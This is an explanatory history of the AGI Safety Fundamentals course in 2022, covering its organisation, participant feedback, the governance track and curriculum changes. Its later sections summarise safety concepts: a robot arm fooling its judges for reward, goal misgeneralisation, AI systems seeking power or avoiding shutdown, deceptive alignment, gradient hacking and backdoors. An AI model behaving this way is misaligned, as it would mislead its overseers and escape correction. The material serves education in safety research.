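# AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2022: the third round, the governance course and Alignment 201

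## How the program began and how a round worked

AGI Safety Fundamentals is a free, part-time seminar program on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Participants read assigned papers and blog posts each week and meet in groups of about five, usually online, to discuss them. EA Cambridge, a student-led group in England, started the program in 2021. The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, and it has run the program since late that year. More than 10,000 people have now taken BlueDot Impact's courses, according to its *About us* page. In 2022 the program was still small and changing fast. The organisers added a full course on AI governance to the original one on alignment, and then an advanced curriculum, Alignment 201.

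The "AGI" in the program's name stands for artificial general intelligence. In an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the curriculum's designer described AGI as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Ngo added that this was not a precise definition, because nobody yet understands what general intelligence consists of. In a later version of the course readings, Ngo defined AGI without comparing it to humans, as AI with cognitive skills that are useful across a range of tasks and not only for those it was trained on.

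AI alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The course readings include researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Participants are then asked to find the gaps in this definition. "What the operator wants" could mean what the operator says, what the operator thinks, or what the operator would think after much longer reflection. The definition also leaves open what it would mean to align a system with a group of people who disagree.

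AI governance is the study and practice of the policies, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. Ngo gave Filan an example of how it differs from alignment. As AI systems take over more of the thinking behind a task, somebody may want to stop them from gaining too much control. Ngo guessed that engineers could not build such a limit into the systems, so regulators or governments would have to decide whether to impose it.

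The "EA" in EA Cambridge stands for effective altruism, which the group described as both a set of ideas about helping as many people as possible and a global movement that looks for the most pressing problems and the most effective ways of addressing them. EA Cambridge is a student group at Cambridge University that runs talks, discussion groups, workshops and research groups, according to its *What We Do*. A company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, was formally in charge of the seminars and worked with leaders of AI safety groups in other countries, according to Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*.

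### The reading group and its problem

In 2020 Cambridge had one regular AI safety activity, a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post its members had read. The group had not decided whether newcomers needed to know machine learning. Keen people came, could not follow the conversation and did not come back. The experienced members also gained little, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas to whoever had come that week. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, and the gaps differed from person to person.

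Beginners outside Cambridge were not much better off. They were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. The forum was not organised, and beginners could not tell an important post from a half-formed one. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask an expert a basic question. Dewi Erwan, who ran the program in its first year, compared the situation to a physicist telling everyone to contribute to quantum physics when no university teaches it.

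Jamie Bernardi, another of the organisers, recalled in a Cambridge college magazine taking four years to reach the front of the field and concluding that others needed a faster route (Bernardi, 2023).

Most people then working in AI safety had taught themselves from the original texts, and some of them suspected that anyone serious would do the same without a course. The organisers agreed that a person willing to do this might well make a good researcher. But they replied that even very able people lose a lot of time assembling their own reading list and may still miss the most important pieces, and that a field eventually needs more people than the few who will put up with that. Another worry was that a course about AGI would inspire some participants to build it rather than make it safe. The organisers pointed out that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, but this was weak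 evidence because applicants to a safety course would be expected to say so.

RAISE, an earlier project to create an online AI safety course, had closed before the Cambridge program began. In a note added to *RAISE post-mortem* in November 2021, its author asked why the newer course was doing better and ruled out money, seniority and time as the main explanation. The Cambridge organisers had used existing texts, while RAISE had tried to write its own, which made the work many times larger. Ngo attributed the decision to use existing texts to a lack of time to write much new material, and said the format came from other seminar programs that effective altruism groups ran at universities. Ngo also thought it had helped to start from a specific group of people with a specific problem and to make the smallest thing that would solve it.

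### The two rounds of 2021

The program began with a conversation between Erwan and Ngo in November 2020 about the state of the Cambridge reading group. Ngo was then a doctoral student at Cambridge and had worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. He offered to put together a structured curriculum, and at first the two seem to have planned little more than an introductory course for people joining the reading group.

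The first round ran from January to March 2021 with ten participants, all leaders of local AI safety groups in various countries. Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on which Hubinger was lead author, later became one of the course readings. The round tested the curriculum and trained the ten participants to be facilitators, who lead a cohort's weekly discussion, in later rounds.

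Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and in late May 2021 the organisers opened applications to anyone. Erwan had expected about 50 applications. Erwan later gave the total as both 268 and 258 in the same account, without explaining the difference, and another organiser, writing later, remembered 230. Lockdowns may have increased the number, since many people were at home and looking for things to do online. The organisers accepted 168 participants, a little under two thirds of applicants on either of Erwan's figures, and recruited 28 facilitators. Five facilitators took two cohorts each, making 33 cohorts in total. Most of the people involved lived outside the United Kingdom. A few cohorts replaced the last three weeks with a short set of governance readings.

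### From application to project

A round began with an application form. In summer 2021 the organisers used the answers to rank the people they accepted by how much they already seemed to know about AI safety, how skilled they were in machine learning, and how far along they were in their careers. They ranked the facilitators in the same way. They wanted to group people with similar backgrounds to avoid the reading group's problem, where beginners got lost and experts got bored.

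Scheduling was harder than matching people by knowledge, because all the members of a cohort had to be free at the same hour every week. The organisers grouped participants into batches of fifteen who were next to each other in the ranking, added three facilitators of similar standing to each batch, and polled everyone online about their free hours. A program by Thomas Woodside, one of the collaborators, then collected the answers and searched for three weekly times, each to suit a different group of five participants and a facilitator.

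Facilitators could attend a one-hour workshop to practise handling a difficult discussion, and they had a written guide with prompts for every week. They were not necessarily experts. The organisers roughly classified 11 of the 28 as having the machine learning background of a computer science undergraduate, 13 as having practical skills but no doctorate, and only four as above that level. All had read about AI safety before, some much more than others.

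The summer round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for people who knew little about it. For the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading a week and then discussed it with their cohort on a 90-minute video call. The curriculum also included exercises, mostly longer questions to think about alone. In one exercise from a later version, participants consider what makes intelligence general by working out which mental skills that humans evolved for their ancestral environment are still useful today and which have become less useful. Ngo told readers of that version to expect some of the reading to confuse them, since the purpose of the meetings was to clear up confusion.

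The organisers also arranged five talks by AI safety researchers, two online socials and a channel that paired volunteers at random for a weekly chat, alongside the cohorts. About 30 people came to a typical talk and about ten to each social.

A round ended with a capstone project that each participant chose. In summer 2021 the project was optional and meant to take around ten hours over four weeks, after which participants met again to discuss the results. Some wrote blog posts or papers, and others used the time to practise machine learning.

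### What the summer 2021 participants reported

About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of their discussions. This is a good rate for a free online course with nothing to enforce attendance. It is also the round's most reliable result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. The other results come from a feedback form that 83 people, about half of those accepted, had filled in by mid-November. The respondents probably include few people who stopped attending early.

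On the form, respondents put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and their chance before the program at 57.5%. The organisers reported this as a 10% increase, although it is a rise of 10.5 percentage points. Erwan put both questions on the same form because people applying for a place may overstate their commitment, which would make their answers a poor baseline. That is a fair concern, but people who have just spent two months of evenings on a subject may remember being more doubtful at the start than they were. There was also no comparison group, and some respondents would have moved closer to the field without the program. The program was mostly working with people who were already partly persuaded, since the average starting figure was 57.5%.

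The 15 facilitators who returned their own form estimated that, on average, 1.5 members of their cohort were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. Cohorts had about five members, so this is somewhat less than a third.

Some respondents also moved the other way, which an average doesn't show. One had played with the idea of AI safety work for five years and came out fairly certain that it was the wrong career. The program was partly meant to help people decide, so that should count as a success, even though it lowers the average. Opinions about the danger itself shifted less than one might expect. Of the respondents, 49% reported no change in their concern about AI risks, 42% had become more concerned, and 5% less concerned.

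Respondents also scored the parts of the program out of ten.

| Part of the program | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Own facilitator | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Discussions | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Speaker events | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Readings | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Capstone project | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Exercises | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Respondents rated the people and the conversations slightly higher than the texts, which suits a program whose texts were mostly free online. Many valued the weekly meeting because it made them do the reading. The exercises scored badly because facilitators rarely brought them up, so participants stopped doing them. The capstone score is harder to interpret because it has the widest spread in the table and most of the low marks came from people who had not finished a project. Many of those who did the work wanted more time, more guidance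 or a partner.

Participants reported spending 4.8 hours a week on the program, well over the 3.5 hours that the reading and meeting should have taken. Even so, respondents often said they were still confused about several central ideas, including outer alignment (giving an AI system a training signal that matches what people want) and inner alignment (making sure the goal the system learns matches that signal). Some found the readings too philosophical and asked for more about the AI systems of the time.

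### What the organisers wanted to fix

Erwan put the lack of a proper team first in a long list of mistakes. Erwan had delegated some tasks but kept the rest, including finding substitute sessions for people who had missed theirs, supporting facilitators and organising the talks. This caused several other problems. The organisers announced some talks too late and didn't publish the full details of the capstone project until around the sixth week. A talk on how research affects the world, which would have helped people choose a project, took place when the projects were nearly over. For 2022, Erwan planned to build a team whose members each had specific duties.

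The application form had relied on open questions, such as what the applicant would like to learn about AI safety. Some people wrote at length and others wrote one sentence, which made the answers slow to judge and the decisions inconsistent. Erwan thought the organisers had probably turned down good candidates who gave brief answers. The new form asked directly about experience and offered fixed options.

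Scheduling went worst. The polling tool, LettuceMeet, showed people in India only one hour of the day instead of twenty-four, so the organisers had to send them a different poll and copy the answers across by hand. For people in California, the Sunday column started at four in the afternoon and ran into Monday without a label marking the change. The poll also showed the dates of the first week, and many participants thought it covered only that week, but the organisers needed their availability for the whole program. Work began on a replacement inside Airtable, the database the organisers already used.

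Some cohorts thrived, while a few shrank to almost nothing. Erwan attributed this to uneven facilitators, poor matching and the difficulty of rescheduling across time zones, and admitted that the organisers had been slow to act when somebody missed more than one session. For the next round, the organisers planned to keep reserve facilitators ready, let participants join another cohort for a week when they couldn't make their usual time, and move people out of failing cohorts before they emptied.

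## The January 2022 round and its new governance course

The next round ran from January to March 2022 and was the first to offer two tracks. The organisers aimed the alignment track at people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research. The new governance track was for people considering careers in policy and had its own full set of readings. Applications for both closed on 15 December 2021. Most discussions would be online, but the organisers hoped to set up some in-person cohorts, partly because they thought these would help form local AI safety groups.

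### Counting the rounds

The organisers advertised this as the program's third round, counting the trial with ten group leaders in early 2021 and the open round that summer. In a 2024 review, however, BlueDot Impact called it the second iteration of the alignment course. BlueDot Impact didn't explain the difference, but it probably left out the trial because it was not open to everyone.

The organisers were already mixing the two ways of numbering the rounds in 2022. In an August advertisement for a software contractor, *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, Bernardi, posting as Jamie B (2022), called the summer 2021 round the second iteration but also wrote that 650 people had applied to "round 2". That figure only makes sense for the January 2022 round, because fewer than 270 people had applied in summer 2021.

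No other global round of either course appears to have run in 2022. At the end of August, Bernardi was still collecting registrations of interest for the next round, and later in the year Ngo told readers of the alignment curriculum that it would start in February 2023. The organisers intended to run the governance course again in early 2023, but the round they later advertised ran from July to September.

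### Applications, places and cost

According to BlueDot Impact, the alignment track received 450 applications and the organisers made 342 offers. The offer rate was 76%, up from a little under two thirds in summer 2021, and the number of places roughly doubled. Before the round, Erwan had been unsure whether to admit as many people as possible or to concentrate on the applicants most likely to contribute to research, and doubted that the organisers could reliably identify them. The high offer rate put the round closer to the first option.

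BlueDot Impact put the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. Its review treats all 342 people with offers as participants, but the total would be lower if some never started and BlueDot Impact left them out of the average.

At five participants per cohort, 342 people would make about 68 cohorts. The curriculum allowed groups of four to six, which gives a range of 57 to 86. These are estimates because BlueDot Impact's review does not include the number of cohorts or facilitators. If the same share of facilitators led two cohorts as in summer 2021, the alignment track needed about 58 facilitators, more than twice as many as the whole program had used six months earlier.

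### Finding facilitators

Erwan had expected a shortage of knowledgeable facilitators to limit the round. The organisers had been inviting people to apply since October. By early December, less than two weeks before the deadline, they were offering each facilitator £800 (about $1,000) so that people with the right knowledge could take part whatever their finances. Facilitators who didn't need the money could donate it to EA Cambridge or to a charitable fund.

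In return, the organisers asked for about four hours a week over eight weeks, which works out at £25 an hour. In another announcement, they asked for two to three hours a week. The higher figure was probably more realistic. Facilitators who returned the feedback form in summer 2021 had spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the program outside the sessions, and each session took another hour and a half.

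Applicants to facilitate had to know at least half of the readings or ideas in one of the two curricula and be able to summarise them for participants. This was not especially demanding for people already in the field. The summer facilitators who returned the form had read an average of 68% of the core readings before they started. The organisers didn't require experience of leading discussions because they again offered training.

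BlueDot Impact recalled that, even with the payment, the organisers struggled to find enough facilitators to match the number and quality of the participants. They sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking whether they were interested or could recommend somebody else. BlueDot Impact called this a significant barrier to growth. The payments may also have taken up more than a third of the £150,000 budget, if the organisers paid £800 for each of 68 cohorts and the figure of £440 per student includes those payments.

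In 2022, the program depended on dozens of facilitators who each had a few spare hours a week. BlueDot Impact later moved away from recruiting a new set of part-time facilitators for every round and began hiring "teaching fellows", who work at least half-time and lead five to ten groups each. It requires candidates to lead a mock discussion before it hires them.

### Running the round by hand

Two team members spent two weeks evaluating applications. Assuming ordinary working weeks, this is about 20 minutes for each of the 450 alignment applications, even with the new form. One person then worked full-time on logistics for another three months. This left limited time for improving the sessions, helping the most engaged participants or running events, although running more events had been one of Erwan's main plans for the round.

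Much of the work went into forming cohorts. In the August job post, Jamie Bernardi estimated that this took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a program. The organisers now had their own web page for collecting people's availability, but their scheduling tools were not fully connected, and the engineer who had worked on them was leaving. For a program of 500, finding a different group for people who couldn't make their usual time took another five to ten hours a week.

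Bernardi named this software as a major reason the organisers could not run the program more often. Demand was strong, with 650 people registering interest in the next round by August, before the organisers had promoted it through their usual channels. Bernardi wanted a system that could handle more than 500 people at a time without much extra work, so that each program could run at least once more a year. The same small team was also running a course on alternative proteins, which had attracted 400 participants in its second round.

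The organisers did not keep reliable attendance records either. They asked facilitators to fill in a form after each session saying who had come, but facilitators usually ignored it. Erwan had planned automatic reminders for facilitators who did not return the form, and automatic emails offering another group to participants who missed a session. Whether or not the organisers finished these, the problem remained. BlueDot Impact admitted that in 2022 it had "no idea" who attended each session or whether participants were doing the readings.

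As a result, nobody can compare the round's attendance with that of summer 2021. The figure of 342 for the alignment track is the number of people who received an offer, some of whom may have dropped out early or never started.

BlueDot Impact also criticized the teaching, describing the 2022 curriculum as a static list of resources and the discussion plans as a few open-ended prompts. It was making a comparison with its current courses, which it had a reason to present as much better. Its admission about attendance is easier to trust because it makes BlueDot Impact's own figures for the round less certain.

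### Why a separate governance course

The alignment curriculum already ended with a week on governance. In summer 2021 some participants wanted more, so the organisers put together the short set of readings for the governance cohorts. Only three of the 28 facilitators that summer specialised in policy or governance.

One participant complained that one of the readings, a research agenda for AI governance, seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions more than it conveyed knowledge. This was partly a criticism of the field, which was still young, but it also showed that the course needed better material if people were going to spend two months on it.

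Organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, designed the new curriculum with Ngo and had help from AI governance researchers. Erwan singled out one contributor, Mauricio, for how much work he had done. The organisers released the curriculum at the end of November 2021, about two weeks before applications closed.

*AI Governance Course*, the announcement, presented the course as an introduction to the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It argued that newcomers had no single introduction that was broad and detailed, gave them a reason to keep up with the reading, told them about careers and could serve large numbers of people. It added that even a few of these qualities could be hard to find. The organisers had made much the same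 argument for the alignment course a year earlier.

The course was to last 11 weeks and take two to four hours a week. Participants would have eight weeks of readings, group discussions and talks, then four weeks for a capstone project. That adds up to 12 weeks, so the last week of reading presumably overlapped with the start of the project.

When asked about the following year, the author said the course would probably run at least once a year, but did not want to promise this before seeing how the first version went. The author also suggested starting on the most interesting readings straight away, because a six-month delay could matter to someone considering a career change.

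An early 2022 facilitator went further in a comment on *AI strategy career pipeline*, estimating that the curriculum alone provided about 90% of the course's value. The commenter encouraged people to work through it independently rather than wait for a place, but acknowledged that the discussions might have changed since. This is one person's impression and fits poorly with the summer 2021 feedback on the value of the weekly meetings. The estimate may hold for people who would finish the curriculum without a group, but not for those who would leave it unread.

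### What participants read about governance

The weekly topics of the January 2022 course are hard to recover. The announcement included details of the curriculum, but its author later deleted them as largely outdated and directed readers to a newer version. The copy on the forum LessWrong, titled *AI Governance Fundamentals curriculum and application*, also lacks these details. The versions that can be dated are from 2023, after major updates, so they are not a reliable guide to the original eight weeks.

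The closest dated evidence is the governance week in the alignment curriculum, which Ngo published in October 2021 for the same round. Alignment participants had four core readings that week, which Ngo expected to take about two hours. The first, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, surveys the field and presents much of its work as field-building, or increasing the number and skill of people who could advise on AI when important decisions arise. Another, by Jesse Clifton, treats governance as a matter of preventing failures of cooperation. Luke Muehlhauser's account of grants for AI governance work gives examples of research that had already proved useful.

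The longest reading was most of Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colours. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back, so continuing to draw is dangerous unless societies become much better at controlling what people do with new technologies. Ngo assigned the essay only up to the section on preventive policing, which discusses one of the more troubling forms this control could take.

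These four texts show what Ngo thought someone on the technical track should know about governance. The governance course spent eight weeks on the subject instead of one, but it was still meant for beginners. A Toronto reading group that later used the published curriculum described it, in *AI governance high energy reading group 3*, as a broad overview of the basics that assumed little prior knowledge and favoured short readings. The group read and discussed each text during the meeting, so nobody had to prepare. The Centre for Effective Altruism, in a list of resources updated in October 2023, recommended the curriculum as preparation for both research and policy work.

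By 2023 the course covered specific plans for avoiding a disaster, and BlueDot Impact (2023) asked participants to examine two of them. In the first, cautious actors would hold a lead in AI and use it to reduce the risks. The second would bring more actors into the cautious group, perhaps through treaties that let each side check the other's compliance without exposing private information. The course also briefly covered rules for AI companies, ways of preventing misuse, proposals to slow down AI development, and a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. The last week covered ways to contribute, including policy work, research on strategy and technical work that supports governance.

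Reading lists from later cohorts can include material published after the original curriculum was released, so they are not a safe guide to the 2022 course. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a participant's reading list, includes Sam Clarke's overview of the AI governance landscape, which Clarke published on 18 January 2022, seven weeks after that release. Other entries date from 2023. The list also has a reading theme for week ten, when the official course had already moved on to projects, so the participant may have chosen some of the readings themselves.

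The 2022 track was for people considering careers in policy or governance. In 2023 the organisers named three more specific groups: people with policy experience, people with technical skills they could apply to governance, and students or others early in their careers. They sorted cohorts by policy expertise and added a weekly one-hour Q&A with an expert, which raised the commitment to about five hours a week.

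### How many people took the governance course

The 342 offers were for the alignment course only. The organisers do not seem to have published an equivalent figure for governance, but two totals in Jamie Bernardi's August job post allow a guess. He reported 650 applications. If that total covers both tracks, subtracting the 450 for alignment leaves 200 for governance. He also reported 15, 230 and 520 participants in successive rounds, and subtracting the 342 alignment offers from 520 leaves 178.

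The second result is probably too high. Bernardi's numbers for the earlier rounds are well above the ten and 168 participants that the organisers reported elsewhere, so the count may include non-participants. If the 520 included one facilitator for every five participants, for instance, only about 90 people would be left for the governance track. The governance track was therefore probably much smaller than the alignment track, but any more exact figure would be a guess.

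BlueDot Impact's own timeline dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, not to the January 2022 course, mostly because a different organisation was running the program in early 2022, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. Bernardi later recalled that the organisers founded BlueDot Impact that August, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation, after demand for the courses had grown sharply. In *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, they explained that they wanted an organisation that could focus solely on courses. They had spent the preceding months working with teaching experts, formalising their course design and building systems to help participants meet each other. BlueDot Impact first ran its own governance course in July 2023.

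The timeline is inconsistent about this, though. For 2022, it lists the launch of BlueDot Impact's first AI safety course, with 400 participants. The only round of about that size started in January, seven months before BlueDot Impact existed. The timeline thus includes the alignment track that the team ran at Cambridge but leaves out the governance track that ran beside it. The organisation's move into governance can fairly be dated to 2023, but the program had been teaching the subject as a full course since January 2022.

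## The revised alignment readings and the Alignment 201 curriculum

Ngo kept revising the alignment readings while the organisers built the governance course. The January 2022 round used the version he had published the previous October. A much-changed version followed later in 2022, and another replaced it before the next round began in February 2023. The middle version fell between rounds, so it probably reached mostly independent readers and local groups.

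All three versions opened with an optional week on machine learning and ended with a project. The weeks in between covered the topics below. The 2023 topics come from a facilitator's record, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

| Week | October 2021 | Later 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
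| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight |
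| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers | Governance, or agent foundations |

### What changed during 2022

The later-2022 version kept most of the titles but changed much of the reading under them. Ten of the core readings Ngo assigned date from 2022. In one of these, a short post called *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that machine learning systems tend to develop new behaviours as they grow, and that these behaviours are hard to predict with standard approaches.

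In the week on learning from humans, Ngo moved inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, to the optional list. He added three 2022 papers on language models. Ouyang and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, Saunders and colleagues trained them to write critiques that help people notice flaws, and Perez and colleagues used a language model to search for failures automatically. The summer 2021 participants had asked for more about current systems. These papers met that request, which may or may not be why Ngo added them.

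Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. In October 2021 it shared a week with research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under the title "Other paradigms for safety work". The revision gave interpretability the whole week and raised its core reading from 60 minutes to 95. Some of that reading covered mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers start from single neurons and work out how they combine to represent larger ideas.

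Other researchers start from a human concept and look for it in the network, often with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activity. BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability* introduces this technique. If a probe can detect from a chess program's internal activity whether a king is under attack, the network must contain that information in some form. McGrath and colleagues used such methods to study how the program AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts. In one of the 2022 readings, Meng and colleagues went further and edited facts stored in a language model.

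One of the week's exercises covered a problem with relying on such tools. If developers detect an unwanted pattern of thought and train the network to avoid it, the same pattern may persist, spread out in a form they can no longer detect. Participants had to design an experiment to test whether this had happened.

### Agent foundations and governance

MIRI's research moved to week 7 under the name agent foundations. The field looks for better theories of AI systems that are part of the world they act in. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why this is difficult in *Embedded Agency* (2019) by contrasting two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen, acts on only through the controller, and can hold entirely in his mind. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Narrated* has an audio version of the opening.

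Most theories of rational agents assume an agent like Alexei, who is outside his environment and larger than it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She can't hold all of it in her mind, and a complete model of it would have to include her. A real AI system would be in Emmy's position, which researchers understand much less well.

Week 7 also had to cover governance and careers, so governance and agent foundations both lost time. Core reading on governance fell from 125 minutes to 50. The texts by Dafoe and Clifton stayed, Muehlhauser's account of grants became optional, and Bostrom's essay on dangerous technologies was removed. Agent foundations fell from 55 minutes to at most 30. The cut to governance mattered less than it might have, because a full governance curriculum now existed and Ngo directed interested readers to it.

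In 2023 governance regained a week of its own by default, though a cohort could choose agent foundations instead. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* comes from a facilitator who preferred governance but whose cohort chose agent foundations. BlueDot Impact left agent foundations out of the eight-week course it ran in October 2024.

### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Week 2 of the October 2021 version covered both outer and inner alignment, two of the ideas that had confused summer participants. In the next version, Ngo called the corresponding failures reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and the 2023 version covered each in a separate week.

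Reward misspecification means that training gives high rewards to behaviour nobody wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to grab a ball. The arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and the people judging it gave it rewards because it looked as though it had succeeded. Human feedback can fail in a similar way with language models. According to BlueDot Impact's *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence*, fine-tuning with human feedback makes models invent facts less often but also makes the remaining inventions harder to spot.

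Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose an AI system is rewarded for leaving a maze, and every exit in training has a green door. The system may learn to head for green doors, and nobody will notice because this earns full reward in training. In a new maze where the green door leads to a cupboard, it will navigate skilfully to the cupboard instead of the exit. A participant's notes from February 2023, *AGI Fundamentals*, list the same sequence in general terms: a correct specification, a policy that fits it on the training data, a change of circumstances, and then the pursuit of an undesired goal.

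This is possible because the reward shapes the system only during training. Ngo's notes for facilitators and participants explain that the system does not refer to the reward while carrying out a task, so its motivations need not match the reward exactly. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them caring directly about other things that used to go along with it. People who choose not to have children show how far human motivations can differ from what evolution selected for.

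The new terms did not match the old ones exactly. BlueDot Impact's *Goal misgeneralisation* treats goal misgeneralisation and inner misalignment as roughly equivalent, but defines goal misgeneralisation by how a system behaves in new situations and inner misalignment by what it has learned internally. The behavioural definition is easier for beginners to use because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

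The other half of week 2 in 2023 covered instrumental convergence, the course's main reason for treating a wrong goal as dangerous. Gaining resources, avoiding being switched off and acquiring power may all be useful to systems with very different goals. If so, even a small error in a system's goal could lead to a large conflict with people.

The question of whether AGI would have large-scale goals got less attention as the readings changed. After the October 2021 version came out, a former participant told Ngo that the week 2 readings assumed it would. Before the course, this participant had never considered that it might not. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and added part of a report on it by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's report became optional in the later-2022 version and was still optional in 2023. The 2022 version included a discussion prompt on when it is useful to describe a chess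 program as having the goal of winning, but a cohort could easily skip it.

To make room for the two separate weeks, the 2023 version broke up the weeks on threat models and learning from humans. The readings on human feedback moved to the week on reward misspecification, so participants read about the problem and a partial remedy together. The next two weeks covered scalable oversight, which BlueDot Impact's *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* defines as methods that let people oversee AI systems on tasks too complicated for one person to evaluate.

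One such method divides a task into parts that people can check. Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise sections of a novel and then to summarise the summaries until it had covered the whole book. A person could judge each step without reading the novel. Another method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In the later-2022 version, cohorts tried a simple debate game during their meeting. Ngo wrote that there were stronger arguments that these methods would work on AGI than there were for most machine learning techniques, but that they had been tested less on existing problems. He added that no technique yet had both strong arguments and strong test results.

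### Alignment 201

Someone who finished the introductory course could explain these problems but would still struggle to follow researchers' debates about them. On 12 October, Ngo (2022) published a second set of readings, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, to give readers enough knowledge to understand current research discussions. The prerequisites were the introductory curriculum and courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning, or equivalent knowledge.

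Ngo then advised most people who met these requirements to wait before reading the full curriculum. Anyone planning to work on alignment should usually first get significantly more machine learning experience through their own engineering or research projects. This was unusual advice for a new course, but people can read a lot about alignment without learning to run an experiment. Ngo also warned readers not to assume that researchers agreed on which directions were useful. Because alignment research aims to shape systems that don't exist yet, readers would have to judge for themselves whether a technique might still work on those systems.

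The curriculum lasted nine weeks. Everyone read the same material for five weeks, followed one of three tracks for two weeks, and spent the last two on a literature review or a project proposal.

The reading lists now on BlueDot Impact's website are later copies. Soon after the launch, a commenter on Ngo's announcement recommended a newer text to replace one reading on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only to protect a different goal. The commenter had found that people often struggled with the assigned text but understood the newer one. Ngo had considered the newer text, but it was four times as long and seemed to cover similar ground. Neither text is in the current lists for weeks 1, 3, 4 or 5, which suggests that the readings have changed since.

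The reading lists still give a good idea of the course's level. According to BlueDot Impact's *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, the first week requires *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers, and Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. Both were optional in the introductory curriculum.

Yudkowsky argues that people must align the first dangerously capable AI system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano accepts that there may be no second chance with such a system, but he disputes the further idea that researchers can't learn much from experiments and failures before then. If Christiano is right, work on today's weaker systems can reduce the danger considerably. If that work teaches researchers little about dangerously capable systems, much of the rest of the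 curriculum serves little purpose.

The same week includes another post by Steinhardt, *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*, which bears on this disagreement. The introductory course used Steinhardt to argue that future systems will differ in kind from present ones. This post adds that experimental findings often hold up across such changes, so advanced readers had to reconcile the two claims.

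BlueDot Impact allows 80 minutes for the week's four required readings. In the introductory curriculum, Ngo had estimated 50 minutes for Yudkowsky's post and 30 for Christiano's, or 80 for those two alone.

Week 2 returned to breaking tasks into parts to supervise them better. Week 3 covered preventing misgeneralisation. BlueDot Impact's *Preventing Misgeneralization* includes work on adversarial training, where developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train the system on them. Another reading describes a way to scan networks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a system's behaviour.

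The workload rises most in week 4, when BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability (201)* sets three hours and 40 minutes of core reading, more than twice as much as in the introductory week. The reading covers superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This makes it harder to understand a network one neuron at a time.

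Week 5, BlueDot Impact's "Reasoning about Reasoning", covered the kind of thinking that goes on inside AI systems. The introductory curriculum had an exercise on a test for planning by Guez and colleagues, who checked whether a network performed better when it had more time before acting. Week 5 made their research required reading and added a text on gradient hacking, the possibility that an AI system could influence its own training to keep its goals.

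After that, readers chose between eliciting latent knowledge, agent foundations and the science of deep learning. The agent foundations track went from the introductory essay on Alexei and Emmy to mathematical work such as infra-Bayesianism, which extends standard probability theory to hypotheses that only partly describe the world. The science of deep learning track covered why neural networks learn as well as they do and how their performance changes with size.

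### The diamond in the vault

The track on eliciting latent knowledge dealt with a single open problem, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation. In the example that You On AI Field Guide's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* retells, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and replaces the camera feed with a recording of the diamond on its pedestal. The AI system has an accurate model of what happened, but the owners see the recording and suspect nothing.

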